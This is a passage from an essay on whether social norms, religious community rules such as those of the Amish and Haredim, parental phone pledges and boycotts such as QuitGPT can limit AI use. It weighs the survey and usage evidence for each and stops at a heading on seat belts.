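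People who want to avoid built-in AI have to keep making an effort. The Washington Post found abstainers switching off iPhone features, refusing automated transcription at medical appointments and changing search engines. Defaults that each user must undo make a norm of limiting AI use harder to sustain, because people who never chose AI now look to others like AI users.

People can be exposed to AI without relying on it, though. Someone who glances at an AI summary while looking for a restaurant has not given up any skill worth protecting. A student who finds AI impossible to avoid can still write her own essays, and whether she does matters more for overreliance than whether she encounters AI.

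Employers limit the choice more seriously. A government statistician told the Washington Post that senior managers were pushing staff to use ChatGPT, although he feared that one invented figure would destroy his agency's credibility. A software engineer in Chicago said that his employer has an AI system review every change to its code, so he can't avoid AI without leaving his job. He also described a stigma against people who don't use AI at work. That stigma and the penalty for using AI could easily exist in the same office, if managers expect staff to use it and colleagues think less of them when they do.

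Kemp's figures fit this account. Where AI was available, 78% of employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use used it frequently, compared with 44% of the rest. Managers may be most supportive where AI is most useful, so their influence may not explain the whole gap. But a norm among colleagues to limit AI use would have to compete with the influence of managers, who decide on promotions.

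### What people's answers can't show

Survey estimates of how many people use AI vary widely. Pew found that 51% of American adults never used chatbots, while Navigator Research found eight months later that 22% never used AI. Navigator's own figure had hardly changed since the previous December, so rapid growth can't explain the gap. People probably count different things as AI. In Britain, the consulting firm EY (2026) found that 74% of people had used AI in the past six months, in a survey that counted navigation and customer support as AI. Comparing a survey with its own earlier results is safer than comparing it with another survey.

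The reasons people give for not using AI depend even more on how the question is asked. In Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*, 7% of non-users in the European Union gave privacy and security as their main reason. INE, Spain's statistics office, let people choose several reasons, and 44% chose privacy. Spaniards may worry more than other Europeans, but most of the difference probably comes from the question format. About two thirds of non-users in both surveys said they had no need for AI, so this is the most dependable finding about why people don't use it.

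Records of behaviour avoid some of these problems. Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, cites card data from PNC Bank showing that about 2% of US households pay for an AI subscription. Many people find the free versions good enough, so this is weak evidence of refusal. Weinberg, in *No, everyone is not using AI for everything*, cites Microsoft's usage data, in which just over 30% of working-age Americans spent at least 90 minutes a month on AI services. He concludes that about a third of Americans use AI actively, a third occasionally and a third never, and that many are deliberately limiting their use. But his company, DuckDuckGo, markets itself on letting people switch AI off, which gives him an interest in that conclusion. Usage data doesn't record people's reasons, and low use is just as consistent with indifference, or with getting an answer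 quickly, as with deliberate limits.

### Lasting refusal or late adoption?

The Georgia Tech essay argues that refusal could last. Sceptics usually accept a new technology as it becomes familiar, but people who refuse AI may be more like vegans, who don't start eating meat because they are used to seeing it. Those who refuse AI also include some students, who are normally among the first to take up new technology.

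*3 reasons kids hate AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a survey by the market research firm Numerator. Among people who did not use AI, 57% of Gen Z said they were not open to adopting it, compared with 32% of baby boomers. These figures don't support Lichtenberg's conclusion that older Americans are more open to AI than young ones, because they cover only non-users. Few young people are non-users, and those few are likely to be the most determined to avoid AI. If we apply Numerator's percentages to the shares of non-users found by Gallup (19% of Gen Z) and Pew (77% of people aged 65 and over), about 11% of the young and 25% of the old are closed to AI. The young refusers are a small group with firm opinions, as we would expect from the analogy with veganism.

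A month earlier, Lichtenberg (2026) had argued in *Most of you are rejecting AI* that the holdouts were running out of time. The article relies on a survey of 3,750 executives and employees by WalkMe, a software vendor, in which 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand. Lichtenberg counts them all as avoiding or rejecting AI, although this would include someone who used AI every day and skipped it once.

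YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* provides better evidence for late adoption. It reports that the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% to 51% in about a year. Writing is a task many people would most like to protect, and they can choose whether to use AI for it more freely than in a web search. Among Pew's non-users, 67% said they were unlikely to start using chatbots within twelve months. But 21% thought it at least somewhat likely, and people are not very good at predicting what they will do with a product that keeps changing.

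The two readings may each be right about different people. Developers can win over the uninterested with more useful products and the cautious with more accurate ones, but neither improvement addresses the objection of someone who wants to do her own thinking. Even so, AI improves from year to year much more than meat does, so she will give up more over time by refusing it. If the uninterested and the cautious adopt AI, she will also have fewer people around her who abstain. People whose refusal depended partly on others abstaining may then start using it too.

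## Communities that limit technology together

Some religious communities decide together which technologies their members may use, so that members don't have to refuse one alone. The Amish, Christians best known for travelling by horse and buggy, have done this for more than a century. Haredi Jews, often called ultra-Orthodox, have tried something similar with phones and the internet. Their experience covers decades, compared with weeks for the detox trials.

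Some writers have proposed the Amish as a model for dealing with AI. In *The Amish approach to AI* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024), Ethan Zuckerman asks whether scholars and writers could have "an Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want AI to do for them and whether the changes are worth the downsides.

### How an Amish church decides

The Amish have no national leadership. As the historian Steven Nolt explains in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, they belong to church districts of roughly 16 to 20 households, each with its own Ordnung, a set of agreed rules that covers technology among other things. The Ordnung is almost always unwritten. Members review it twice a year, before communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. A bishop can't decide for the church, but he can delay a vote or overlook a gradual change.

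Much of the deciding happens between these reviews, as somebody tries a new tool, people talk about it, and they watch what neighbouring districts think. After some months or years, the church either tolerates the tool or asks the person to stop. In *Critical Making*, a study of Indiana Amish businesses, Ems describes a man she calls Noah, who put a petrol engine on his corn picker when the work was supposed to rely on horses and people. He picked his own corn and his brother-in-law's, and both men got into trouble. The next year, everyone had an engine. Noah's father had once tried the same thing, but he gave it up because his neighbours were still husking by hand and weren't ready to follow him.

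When the Amish consider a new tool, they mainly ask what it will do to the community. For example, they expect a family that owns a car to scatter in all directions, but they don't think cars are evil, so they may ride in one but not own one. Amish America's *Do Amish use technology?* points out that hiring a driver is expensive and inconvenient enough to discourage frivolous trips. The limits also depend on the place. Schools have the least technology, homes somewhat more, and a builder working far from home may use power tools that his church wouldn't allow in a workshop beside his house.

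A member who breaks the Ordnung usually gets a private visit from a minister or deacon first. If that fails, he may have to confess in front of the congregation, and if he still refuses to change, the church can excommunicate him. Other members then shun him, which can mean refusing to eat or do business with him. Ems says in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* that shunning can be devastating.

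The Amish have grown in number while keeping these limits. Nolt counted nearly 2,200 districts in 2015, with more than 300,000 people. In *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), the journalist Erik German puts the number of churches at about 2,600, a rise of almost a fifth if the two counts are comparable. The growth comes from large families and from young people who stay. Scholars usually estimate that around 85% of those who grow up Amish join the church. So a community can limit technology for generations, at least when the limits are part of a religion and a whole way of life.

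### The telephone

In the early 1900s, Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had telephones at home. Gossip on the lines led to quarrels, and in 1910 the families disconnected their phones together. But a phone was still useful at times, so groups of households put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved phones closer to their workshops. Nolt found advertisements that listed 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, when the owner would be standing beside an outdoor phone.

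In the early 1990s, Amish builders began using mobile phones on sites that had no landlines yet. Many people saw them as another kind of business phone, and the phones might have gained wide acceptance if they had stayed that way. Then they acquired cameras, text messages and, after 2007, fast internet access. In 2014, an Amish businessman warned a group of young people that nobody consistently makes good choices alone, and that a personal phone with internet access hides those choices from everyone who could help.

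In some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, members who had mobile phones gave them up for a box that connects an ordinary cordless phone to the mobile network. The box can't send texts or play videos, and it is hard to hide. Ems describes a similar device, the "black-box phone", used in a settlement that sent out about 100 construction crews every day. It plugs into a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The crew shares it and can hear one another's calls.

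The Amish allowed the telephone but kept it public and inconvenient to use. A family or school could treat a chatbot the same way by allowing it only on a shared computer in a room where others can see the screen.

The telephone example also shows that a group can give up a technology after people have started using it. This is hard to achieve through disapproval alone, because someone has to give it up first. A decision that binds everybody at once removes that need.

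### Workarounds

Most of the strain on these limits comes from business. Amish families are large and farmland is scarce, so many young people open shops or take jobs in town, according to Peaceful Societies' *Amish Adopt, but Question, Modern Technology* (2017). Their customers and suppliers expect to deal with them online.

Noah and his partners in an Amish business lost $200,000 because they had no proper system for tracking stock and had priced their goods too low. They bought computers, but a bishop who worked at the company, the father of one partner, told them to stop. They then gave the computers to an outside supplier under a handshake agreement and kept using them at their own desks. Ems found several such arrangements in her interviews with 34 Amish business and church leaders.

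| Amish business | What it needed | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Construction company | Computers and email | A supplier owns the equipment on paper, and staff use it every day |
| Machine-parts auctioneer | Online sales | Two non-Amish co-owners joined, and the church approved |
| Engine repair shop | Parts that dealers sell only online | The owner faxes his orders to a print shop, which places them |
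| Furniture maker | Email from dealers | A service turns emails into faxes |

These arrangements differ in how much they restrain people. The repairman who sends a fax for every order probably won't spend his evenings online, but the auction company sold about $1.9 million of goods a year on a popular website, and its office manager worked with his email open. Noah thought his arrangement was perhaps a bit silly and felt guilty about it. When Ems suggested that the guilt might keep him from using the computers too freely, he agreed it was possible.

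Another man's experience suggests that workarounds can lead people to give in gradually. A print shop owner told Ems about a bishop who left the local merchants' association because it planned to list its members online. About twenty years later, the bishop's own business had a website, which his church accepted because he had a son who wasn't Amish.

Ems often met people who owned mobile phones although their church forbade it. She thinks this reflects a freedom to adapt tools to one's work and values, and that members who keep their phones out of sight are showing respect for tradition. The historian David Weaver-Zercher is less charitable in *Tech-savvy Amish*, his review of her book for Anabaptist World. He compares her interpretation to hearing that his son respects his values because he breaks the rules only when his father isn't looking. Neighbours can enforce a ban on cars more easily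 than a ban on smartphones, which are easier to hide. Weaver-Zercher describes an "unspoken deal" in which ministers preach against computers and phones but rarely stop business owners from using them, and the owners keep them in out-of-the-way places.

We can't tell from Ems's research how common hidden use is. She mostly interviewed business owners and church leaders, who had more reason than most to use computers, and those with the most to hide may not have talked to her. But the point about visibility applies even more strongly to AI, because someone may notice a hidden smartphone, while a letter written by a chatbot may look like any other letter.

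### Kosher phones

Haredi communities are often large and urban, and their members rely heavily on rabbis for guidance. In 2012, about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis denounce the internet. The leaders originally wanted a total ban, the anthropologist Ayala Fader recalls in Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, but they soon realised this was impossible and settled for filtering. Companies now sell "kosher" phones, which either filter the internet or have no browser. In Israel, a committee of rabbis can also block telephone numbers, according to Israel National News.

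Much of the pressure to follow these limits comes from schools. Many Haredi schools make parents sign a promise not to keep an unfiltered phone or internet connection at home, and they can turn away the children of parents who refuse. Parents who could live with their neighbours' disapproval may still comply to protect their children's places at school.

Even so, the share of Israeli Haredim who use the internet more than doubled between 2008 and 2021, to about two thirds (Wrobel, 2021, *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008*). A telephone survey of 795 people put the figure at around 80% (Israel Internet Association, 2022, *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel*). The limits still had some effect, since young people's access remained restricted and adults used the internet differently from other Israelis. But online business, which lets women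 work from home and men stay anonymous, is now vital to Haredi communities. Like the Amish, they let the technology in by making an exception for work.

### What they have done about AI

Haredi leaders have reacted to AI faster and more openly than the Amish. The Skver Hasidim, one of many Haredi groups, banned it after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In 2025, the Karlin-Stolin Hasidim barred teenagers from using AI on their own and told adults to use it only briefly, for specific information they needed, according to Israel National News.

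In January 2026, rabbis from more than a dozen religious academies and four Hasidic dynasties met in Lakewood, New Jersey. They had learned that people could call or text a chatbot from a phone with no internet access, and nobody in the United States can block these numbers the way the Israeli committee does. The rabbis called for a day of fasting and discussed promoting phones that block AI services. A second meeting followed within days, but The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva* says the fast still had no date.

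One Haredi objection to AI closely resembles the worry about overreliance. Religious study is supposed to involve toil, and a Haredi leader told Keene that a person who gets a talk for the Sabbath meal from AI at the push of a button misses the point. He wants people to open the book and come up with a question and an answer themselves. The learning experiments give his view some support. His objection doesn't depend on chatbots making mistakes, so it would still apply if they improved.

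*The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) describes a letter in which leaders of the Ger Hasidim forbade free conversation with AI, even for earning a living, but allowed limited, filtered use of tools that produce technical output. This rule is more precise than a ban on AI, and it targets the conversations that the rabbis fear could replace their own advice.

These rules have no force outside the group whose leaders made them. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that other Haredim mocked the Lakewood meeting and argued that AI has kosher uses. In Israel, a man from a very conservative community told Spiriton that everyone there used ChatGPT. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026) cites an informal 2025 survey in which 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least weekly, and two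 thirds asked it about religious law. Respondents were probably more comfortable with technology than most Haredim, so the true share could be much lower. Still, the survey suggests that many Haredim use AI despite the warnings.

Filters have struggled to restrict AI. Reporters for Spiriton's article used a computer behind a strict filter in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city in Israel, and within minutes got a chatbot to discuss forbidden subjects such as sexuality and arguments against the existence of God. The man from the conservative community also said that some of his friends had removed their stricter filters because the attempts to control AI made it useless for work. Removing them also weakened the friends' existing limits on other content.

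Amish people seem to use AI much less than other Americans. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* reports two estimates by the historian Marcus Yoder for Holmes County, Ohio, where about 40,000 Amish people live. He thinks that fewer than half of them have internet access, and that fewer than 10% of those who do have tried generative AI. Together, the estimates imply that fewer than 2,000 people, or under 5%, have tried it. Even allowing for the many children among the 40,000, this is far below the half of American adults who use chatbots.

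Most of the people who haven't tried AI have no internet connection, because their churches restricted computers and smartphones long before ChatGPT existed. Their limited use of AI is largely a side effect of those older rules, not a result of disapproval of AI. The limit has the same gap that alarmed the rabbis in Lakewood. One young man whose church bans smartphones researched an excavating machine by calling ChatGPT from his flip phone.

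Amish people who use AI still benefit from keeping it out of the home. In Harrison Dupré's *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, John Wengerd, a 19-year-old who sells chickens, says he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because he has no access to one at home. He rides a horse or feeds the chickens instead. But this boundary isn't perfect. His cousin Daniel, a minister, had ChatGPT help with a Valentine's note to his wife, the kind of use that British participants in the experiments on social judgement disliked most. She noticed that it didn't sound like him, and the family still teases him about it.

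### Is this a norm or a rule?

An Amish congregation votes on its Ordnung and can expel a member who defies it. That makes the Ordnung a rule, even though it is unwritten and the police don't enforce it. A Haredi school likewise enforces a rule when it refuses a child because of her parents' phones. These punishments may be harsher than most legal ones, since many people would rather pay a fine than lose their friends and relatives.

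Norms do much to support these rules. Members watch one another, and parents and ministers explain to children why the limits exist. People also hold back where no rule requires it. The manager of the auction company belonged to a church that allows mobile phones, but he said he wouldn't show his to a neighbour whose church doesn't.

The unspoken deal between ministers and business owners gives some idea of how much of the norm would remain without punishment. Where ministers overlook violations, owners get computers and phones but tend to keep them in a back office. So the norm that survives mostly governs where people use a device and who sees it. Such a norm could reduce overreliance on AI, because a person who leaves AI at work has to think for himself in the evening. But it would do little about gradual disempowerment, which depends heavily on what happens in the office.

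The comparison is rough, since ministers probably ignore violations most often where a business would suffer without the device. The churches that swapped mobile phones for cordless ones also show that people sometimes give up something useful, but they did so after a collective decision, and members could be expelled for defying it. These communities are good evidence that a group can make and enforce its own limits without a state, but much weaker evidence that disapproval alone would be enough.

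### What other societies could copy

The people who live under these limits are self-selected. Amish teenagers choose whether to be baptised, usually between 17 and 21, and those who leave before baptism are not shunned. Suppose 85 of 100 children join the church and 80% of the members obey a rule about phones. Then only 68 of the original 100 live by it. Reporting only the 80% would leave out the people who never joined, which is the same problem as in detox trials that count only the people who finished.

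Whole groups also separate according to which technologies they accept. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) recounts a dispute over kerosene refrigerators that divided a settlement in northern Indiana in the 1980s. Most people wanted them, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small faction moved to Michigan to live without them. Each side then had neighbours who agreed with it. A country that wanted to limit AI couldn't ask everyone who disagreed to leave.

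Those who stay may do so partly because leaving is so hard. Amish children generally finish school after eighth grade, at about 14, and a baptised member who leaves can lose contact with their family. Spiriton interviewed Malki, a 21-year-old who had left a closed Hasidic community about a year earlier. She had grown up believing that the outside world was monstrous and was afraid to contact the organisations that help people leave, so she asked a chatbot about jobs, relationships and how to tell her parents. AI may therefore weaken the isolation that helps keep these limits in place. This was liberating for Malki. A society that copied the Amish method would have to decide how many people it was willing to trap.

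Small size is easier to copy. Nolt's figures imply an average of fewer than 140 people per Amish district, including children, so members know one another and can easily meet Ostrom's conditions for governing themselves. A school class or a small firm could limit AI in the same way for a few tasks. Larger Haredi communities can't rely on neighbours to enforce limits to the same extent, and have turned to filters and blocked numbers.

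Amish limits on technology depend on a surrounding society that has not adopted them, and this is the hardest condition to reproduce. An Amish carpenter can do without a car and a website because his neighbours will drive him and a print shop will advertise for him. If everyone in Indiana lived by his Ordnung, there would be nobody to hire, and the limits would be much harder to live with. A small group that avoids AI could likewise leave the AI work to outsiders, and its members might keep skills that others lose. But the group would still rely on AI, and outsiders would decide how that AI was used.

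The surrounding society also puts pressure on the group. John's cousin Ian Wengerd employs about 30 people at a metal-fabrication company that does some state and federal work. He says he would have to close the business if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. The church that votes on which tools he may use cannot control how quickly his competitors answer their customers.

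## Pledges, pacts and boycotts

An Amish church can vote on a technology and expel a member who defies the vote, but most people belong to no group with that much power over them. In the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*, Cody Cook, a father of three, likes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's advice to keep smartphones from children until high school and social media until they are 16, but asks how he can enforce it when his neighbours don't. His daughter will meet children with phones at school and in the park. Other parents have tried to solve this problem by signing pledges together. People who object to AI companies have mostly turned to boycotts.

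### How a conditional pledge works

A conditional pledge binds the people who sign it only once enough others have signed, so nobody has to abstain alone.

The two students competing for marks show why this helps. An ordinary promise to abstain is risky because a student who abstains while her rival uses AI gets 1, the lowest payoff. A promise that takes effect only if both sign removes that risk. If her rival signs, she gets 3 by signing, because both then abstain, and 2 by refusing, because both then use AI. If he doesn't sign, the promise never takes effect and she gets 2 either way.

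Once the pledge takes effect, however, she could still get 4 by secretly using AI while he abstains. A conditional pledge addresses the fear of abstaining alone but doesn't reduce the temptation to cheat. Preventing cheating still depends on disapproval, which may come more easily when someone has broken a promise to people she knows.

Organisers also have to choose the trigger, the number of signatures that makes the pledge binding. In a hypothetical group of 25 families deciding whether to keep smartphones from their children, five would do it whatever the others did, eight would if at least ten families took part, seven would if at least 18 did, and five never would. With a trigger of ten, 13 families sign and the pact begins, but the seven that need 18 stay out. With a trigger of 18, those seven can safely sign, and the pact covers 20 families. But if three of the 20 never hear about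 it, only 17 sign and the pact never begins. Letting each family name its own number would avoid this problem.

The TikTok experiment gives a rough idea of how many people a pledge might reach. About a fifth of users wanted payment to leave on their own but would have left without it if others were asked to leave too. A pledge could plausibly recruit people like them, though most users wanted payment in both cases.

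### Parents' phone pacts

The American campaign Wait Until 8th, which began in Texas in 2017, uses a conditional pledge. Parents promise not to give their child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, at about 14. The pledge takes effect once ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed. More than 100,000 families have signed, an average of only about one for each of the roughly 100,000 public schools in the United States. Signatures cluster, so some grades reach ten, but many families must have signed pledges that haven't taken effect.

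Smartphone Free Childhood grew out of a WhatsApp group that British parents set up in early 2024. Parents who sign its pact agree to a similar delay and to no social media before 16. Within about six months of the pact's launch, parents had signed it for more than 100,000 children. They can see how many others at their school have signed. This may be as useful as the promise itself if parents underestimate how many others want to wait.

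In 2023, the parents' associations of eight primary schools in Greystones, a town on the Irish coast, jointly adopted a voluntary code that asks families not to give children smartphones until secondary school, which starts at about 12. A town-wide agreement covers the children who spend time together, so it comes closer to Ostrom's condition of clear membership than a national list of signatures does.

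No controlled study seems to have tested whether any of these pacts delays when children get phones. Parents who sign probably meant to wait anyway, so comparing them with parents who don't would overstate the pact's effect. Many schools have also banned phones in the meantime, which makes that effect harder to isolate. Researchers could use the American trigger for a better comparison, following grades where ten or eleven families signed and grades that stopped at eight or nine. The parents should be fairly similar, but only the first group has an active pledge.

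Parents could use the same method for AI. About half of the American parents in the willingness-to-pay experiments would have preferred that no student use it. In a class of 25, that would be about 12 families, enough to reach a trigger of ten if nearly all of them signed. But other families notice a child's phone much sooner than a child's use of a chatbot. If students are graded against each other, families who stay out also gain an advantage over those who join. An AI pact would therefore probably need to have a higher trigger than a phone pact and to cover a task that others can check.

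### QuitGPT

The largest AI campaign of 2026, QuitGPT, asked people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, a loose coalition of activists started it in response to public records showing that Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Donald Trump. The activists later added OpenAI's work for federal agencies to their complaints.

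The QuitGPT campaign took off at the end of February. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", and within hours OpenAI agreed to its own deal with the Pentagon. By June, when OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, QuitGPT had become a youth-led movement concerned with the company's power in general, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

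The claimed number of participants rose quickly. Organisers first counted 17,000 pledges on their website. *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reported a much higher figure, and in March the campaign claimed 2.5 million. *Raving Against the Machine*, a newsletter article, later credited the campaign with over four million cancellations. These numbers don't all measure the same thing. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that the 2.5 million counted not only cancellations but also promises to quit and social media posts about the boycott. Even if all 2.5 million had quit, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

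App data show a real but small effect. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that almost four times as many Americans deleted the app on Saturday, 28 February as on the day before. Yet the number of daily users was only 2% lower than in the previous week. Few people delete an app on a normal day, so deletions can quadruple without greatly reducing the number of users. Visits to the website fell by 17%, but Lee's comparison date was a Monday, when more people are at work, so part of that drop may just reflect the weekend.

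The effect on subscriptions is harder to measure, because people constantly cancel them anyway. In a study of card payments led by the economist Mark Egan, the four big AI providers kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers for a year (Lisa, 2026, *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*). OpenAI had about 50 million paying subscribers in February. If it lost customers at the same rate worldwide, between 27 and 40 million of them would leave within a year, or two to three million a month, without any boycott. So even 2.5 million real cancellations would have looked much like an ordinary month's losses. The study can't separate boycotters from other customers who cancelled, because card records don't show why someone stopped paying, as Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*.

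OpenAI kept growing despite the boycott. Faisal (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users by December and more than 100 million paying subscribers, although the subscriber figure includes business plans and February's did not. OpenAI might have grown faster without the boycott. CTV News reports that it reached one billion users later than planned, but attributes the delay to competition.

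The campaign is more likely to have influenced OpenAI. Three days after the Pentagon deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked ‘Sloppy’* (2026) reports that he was adding terms to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans and to keep intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency from relying on OpenAI's services. But the pressure also came from OpenAI's own employees, as Fortune (2026) notes, and Altman had already said publicly that he shared Anthropic's limits. OpenAI kept the Pentagon as a customer but changed the contract, and the boycott probably contributed to that change, though nobody can say how much.

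### Changing chatbots or using them less

QuitGPT was not meant to reduce the use of AI. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, the historian Rutger Bregman urges readers to cancel their subscriptions and try an alternative. He says he is not against AI and uses it in his work every day.

Many people seem to have taken this advice. Lee found that American downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday of the dispute and by another 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days. On the Monday, they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, but EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* also attributes this to new products and viral marketing, and the steepest growth began in late January, weeks before the Pentagon deal. TechRadar's *New figures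 claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* describes a fall in ChatGPT's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites, while Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot gained. In a growing market, ChatGPT's share can fall even while everyone uses more AI than before.

Bregman argues that the boycott could succeed because cancelling takes ten seconds and the alternatives are just as good. The card study supports this point, finding that customers increasingly treat the main chatbots as close substitutes. But this ease of switching also makes the boycott useless against overreliance. A student who moves from ChatGPT to Claude gives up nothing and will learn no more from her homework. Giving up chatbots altogether would mean a sacrifice every week, which she could not make up for by downloading another app.

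A boycott that only moves customers between AI companies might still help a little against gradual disempowerment. If it makes companies refuse to help governments watch their citizens, it protects people's ability to protest, which Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken, but it does not slow the replacement of human workers.

Some supporters hoped for a tipping point. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* applies a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues, in which small groups agreed on a convention before researchers planted members who pushed for a different one. Once planted members made up about a quarter of a group, the rest usually switched. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would have been 225 million people. The comparison is also weak, because the participants earned money by matching one another. Someone who uses Claude while her friends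 use ChatGPT loses almost nothing, so she can easily switch early, but her friends have little reason to follow.

### Two calls to stop using AI

In the summer of 2026, nearly 150 French artists, intellectuals, lawyers and politicians called for a boycott of all generative AI. Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) names the Nobel Prize-winning novelist Annie Ernaux and the comics artist Enki Bilal among them. The group objects that companies use artists' works without consent, and that AI harms the environment and makes creative jobs less secure.

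The signatures are the only clear measure of participation, and no effect on subscriptions or company conduct is known. A group of 150 people is too small to noticeably reduce AI companies' income. But other writers and artists can learn from the appeal that people they admire disapprove of AI, and by Bicchieri's account, norms depend on such beliefs. The appeal's influence would show up first in what translators and illustrators are willing to admit to one another about using AI, which nobody has measured. Famous authors can also afford to refuse AI, whereas a publisher can replace a translator with it whether or not she uses it herself.

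On 9 September, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, called for a boycott of generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) mainly objects that leading AI companies are doing something they themselves consider extremely dangerous, without public consent or a serious plan. Marcus was reacting partly to a post by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely but worries about engineered diseases, wars started by disinformation, and attacks on infrastructure.

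He wants companies to stop building, or at least deploying, AI that people can't trust to follow instructions. He would end the boycott once they "get their house in order", and he has no objection to older, more predictable kinds of AI such as route planners. He would prefer government action, but he has lost faith that the government will act, so he calls for a boycott as a last resort. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying that the United States should make a deal with China.

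No count of participants or measured effect is available for this call either. OpenAI could respond to QuitGPT by rewriting a contract over a weekend, but Marcus argues that the companies don't know how to make their models reliable. A company that can't meet the demand has little reason to try to win the boycotters back, so the boycotters would have to hold out for years. Restraint in using AI would require roughly the same persistence, but nothing in the appeal helps people keep it up. Neither Marcus nor the French signatories proposed a conditional pledge, which might have reassured people who were afraid to be the first to stop.

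### When boycotts have worked

Research on earlier boycotts gives campaigners some reason for hope. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies that made the national news between 1990 and 2005. A sizeable minority won some concession, usually without cutting sales much. Boycotts were more likely to succeed when they attracted a lot of press coverage and when the company's reputation or sales were already slipping. These results overstate the success of boycotts in general, because most never reach a national newspaper.

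OpenAI changed its Pentagon contract within days, before it could have lost much income, which fits this account. Bregman's remark that OpenAI was already losing market share fits it too. But concern for reputation can only lead a company to do things that improve its reputation. A firm can apologise for a contract and keep its business, but it can't satisfy people who want it to sell less AI without giving up business.

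Boycotts do sometimes hurt companies by reducing their sales. After conservatives boycotted the beer Bud Light in 2023, its American sales fell by about a quarter and stayed low. Bregman lists the case as a success for the same reason that he is hopeful about QuitGPT. But the boycotters were protesting against a brand and mostly bought other beer, so the case doesn't show how to get people to drink less.

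Bregman's other examples were harder than he suggests when he describes effective boycotts as narrow and easy. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 was narrow, but Black residents had to walk or share cars for 381 days. Churches held the mass meetings and helped to organise the car pools, which gave participants something like the shared institution that AI boycotters lack. The Montgomery boycott and the boycott of Nestlé over baby formula, which began in 1977, both put pressure on an opponent, and in each case a rule made the result last. Segregation on the buses ended when the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against it, and the Nestlé boycott ended after the company agreed to follow an international marketing code.

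### Customers beyond a boycott's reach

The most serious objection to all three campaigns is that consumers are only part of the market. Clubic notes that AI is now built into search engines, phones and office software, and that businesses buy it too. Business customers already provide about 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and the company expected their share to reach half by the end of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. At that point, a boycott that cut OpenAI's consumer revenue by a tenth would reduce its total revenue by only 5%.

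QuitGPT fell far short of that. Even if all 2.5 million people had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled for a year, OpenAI would have lost $600 million, or 2.4% of the $25 billion it expected to earn in 2026. Only 2.9% of the American consumers in the card study paid for AI, so most people have no subscription to cancel.

Bregman replies in part that OpenAI spends far more than it earns and depends on investors, who watch its subscriber numbers closely, so a cancellation can do more damage by worrying them than by reducing income. He also tells people with free accounts to delete the app, because their conversations help the company improve its models. A campaign against one company also doesn't require anyone to avoid built-in AI. This reply works fairly well for QuitGPT, but it doesn't help the French signatories or Marcus, whose followers would still come across built-in AI.

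Large customers can also press a company to do the opposite of what consumers want. Anthropic gained users by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. The administration also barred companies that do business with the military from working with Anthropic, according to the Irish Examiner. A company considering a similar refusal would have to weigh the added revenue from $20 subscriptions against losing the business of a government and its suppliers.

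## Public health campaigns

Volunteers run most pledges and boycotts, and those about AI are less than a year old. Governments and charities have spent decades trying to change how people smoke, drink and drive, so health campaigns offer the longest record of deliberate attempts to create social norms. But laws and taxes often changed at the same time, so if smoking falls after both an advertising campaign and a tax rise, either could be the cause.

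### Seat belts

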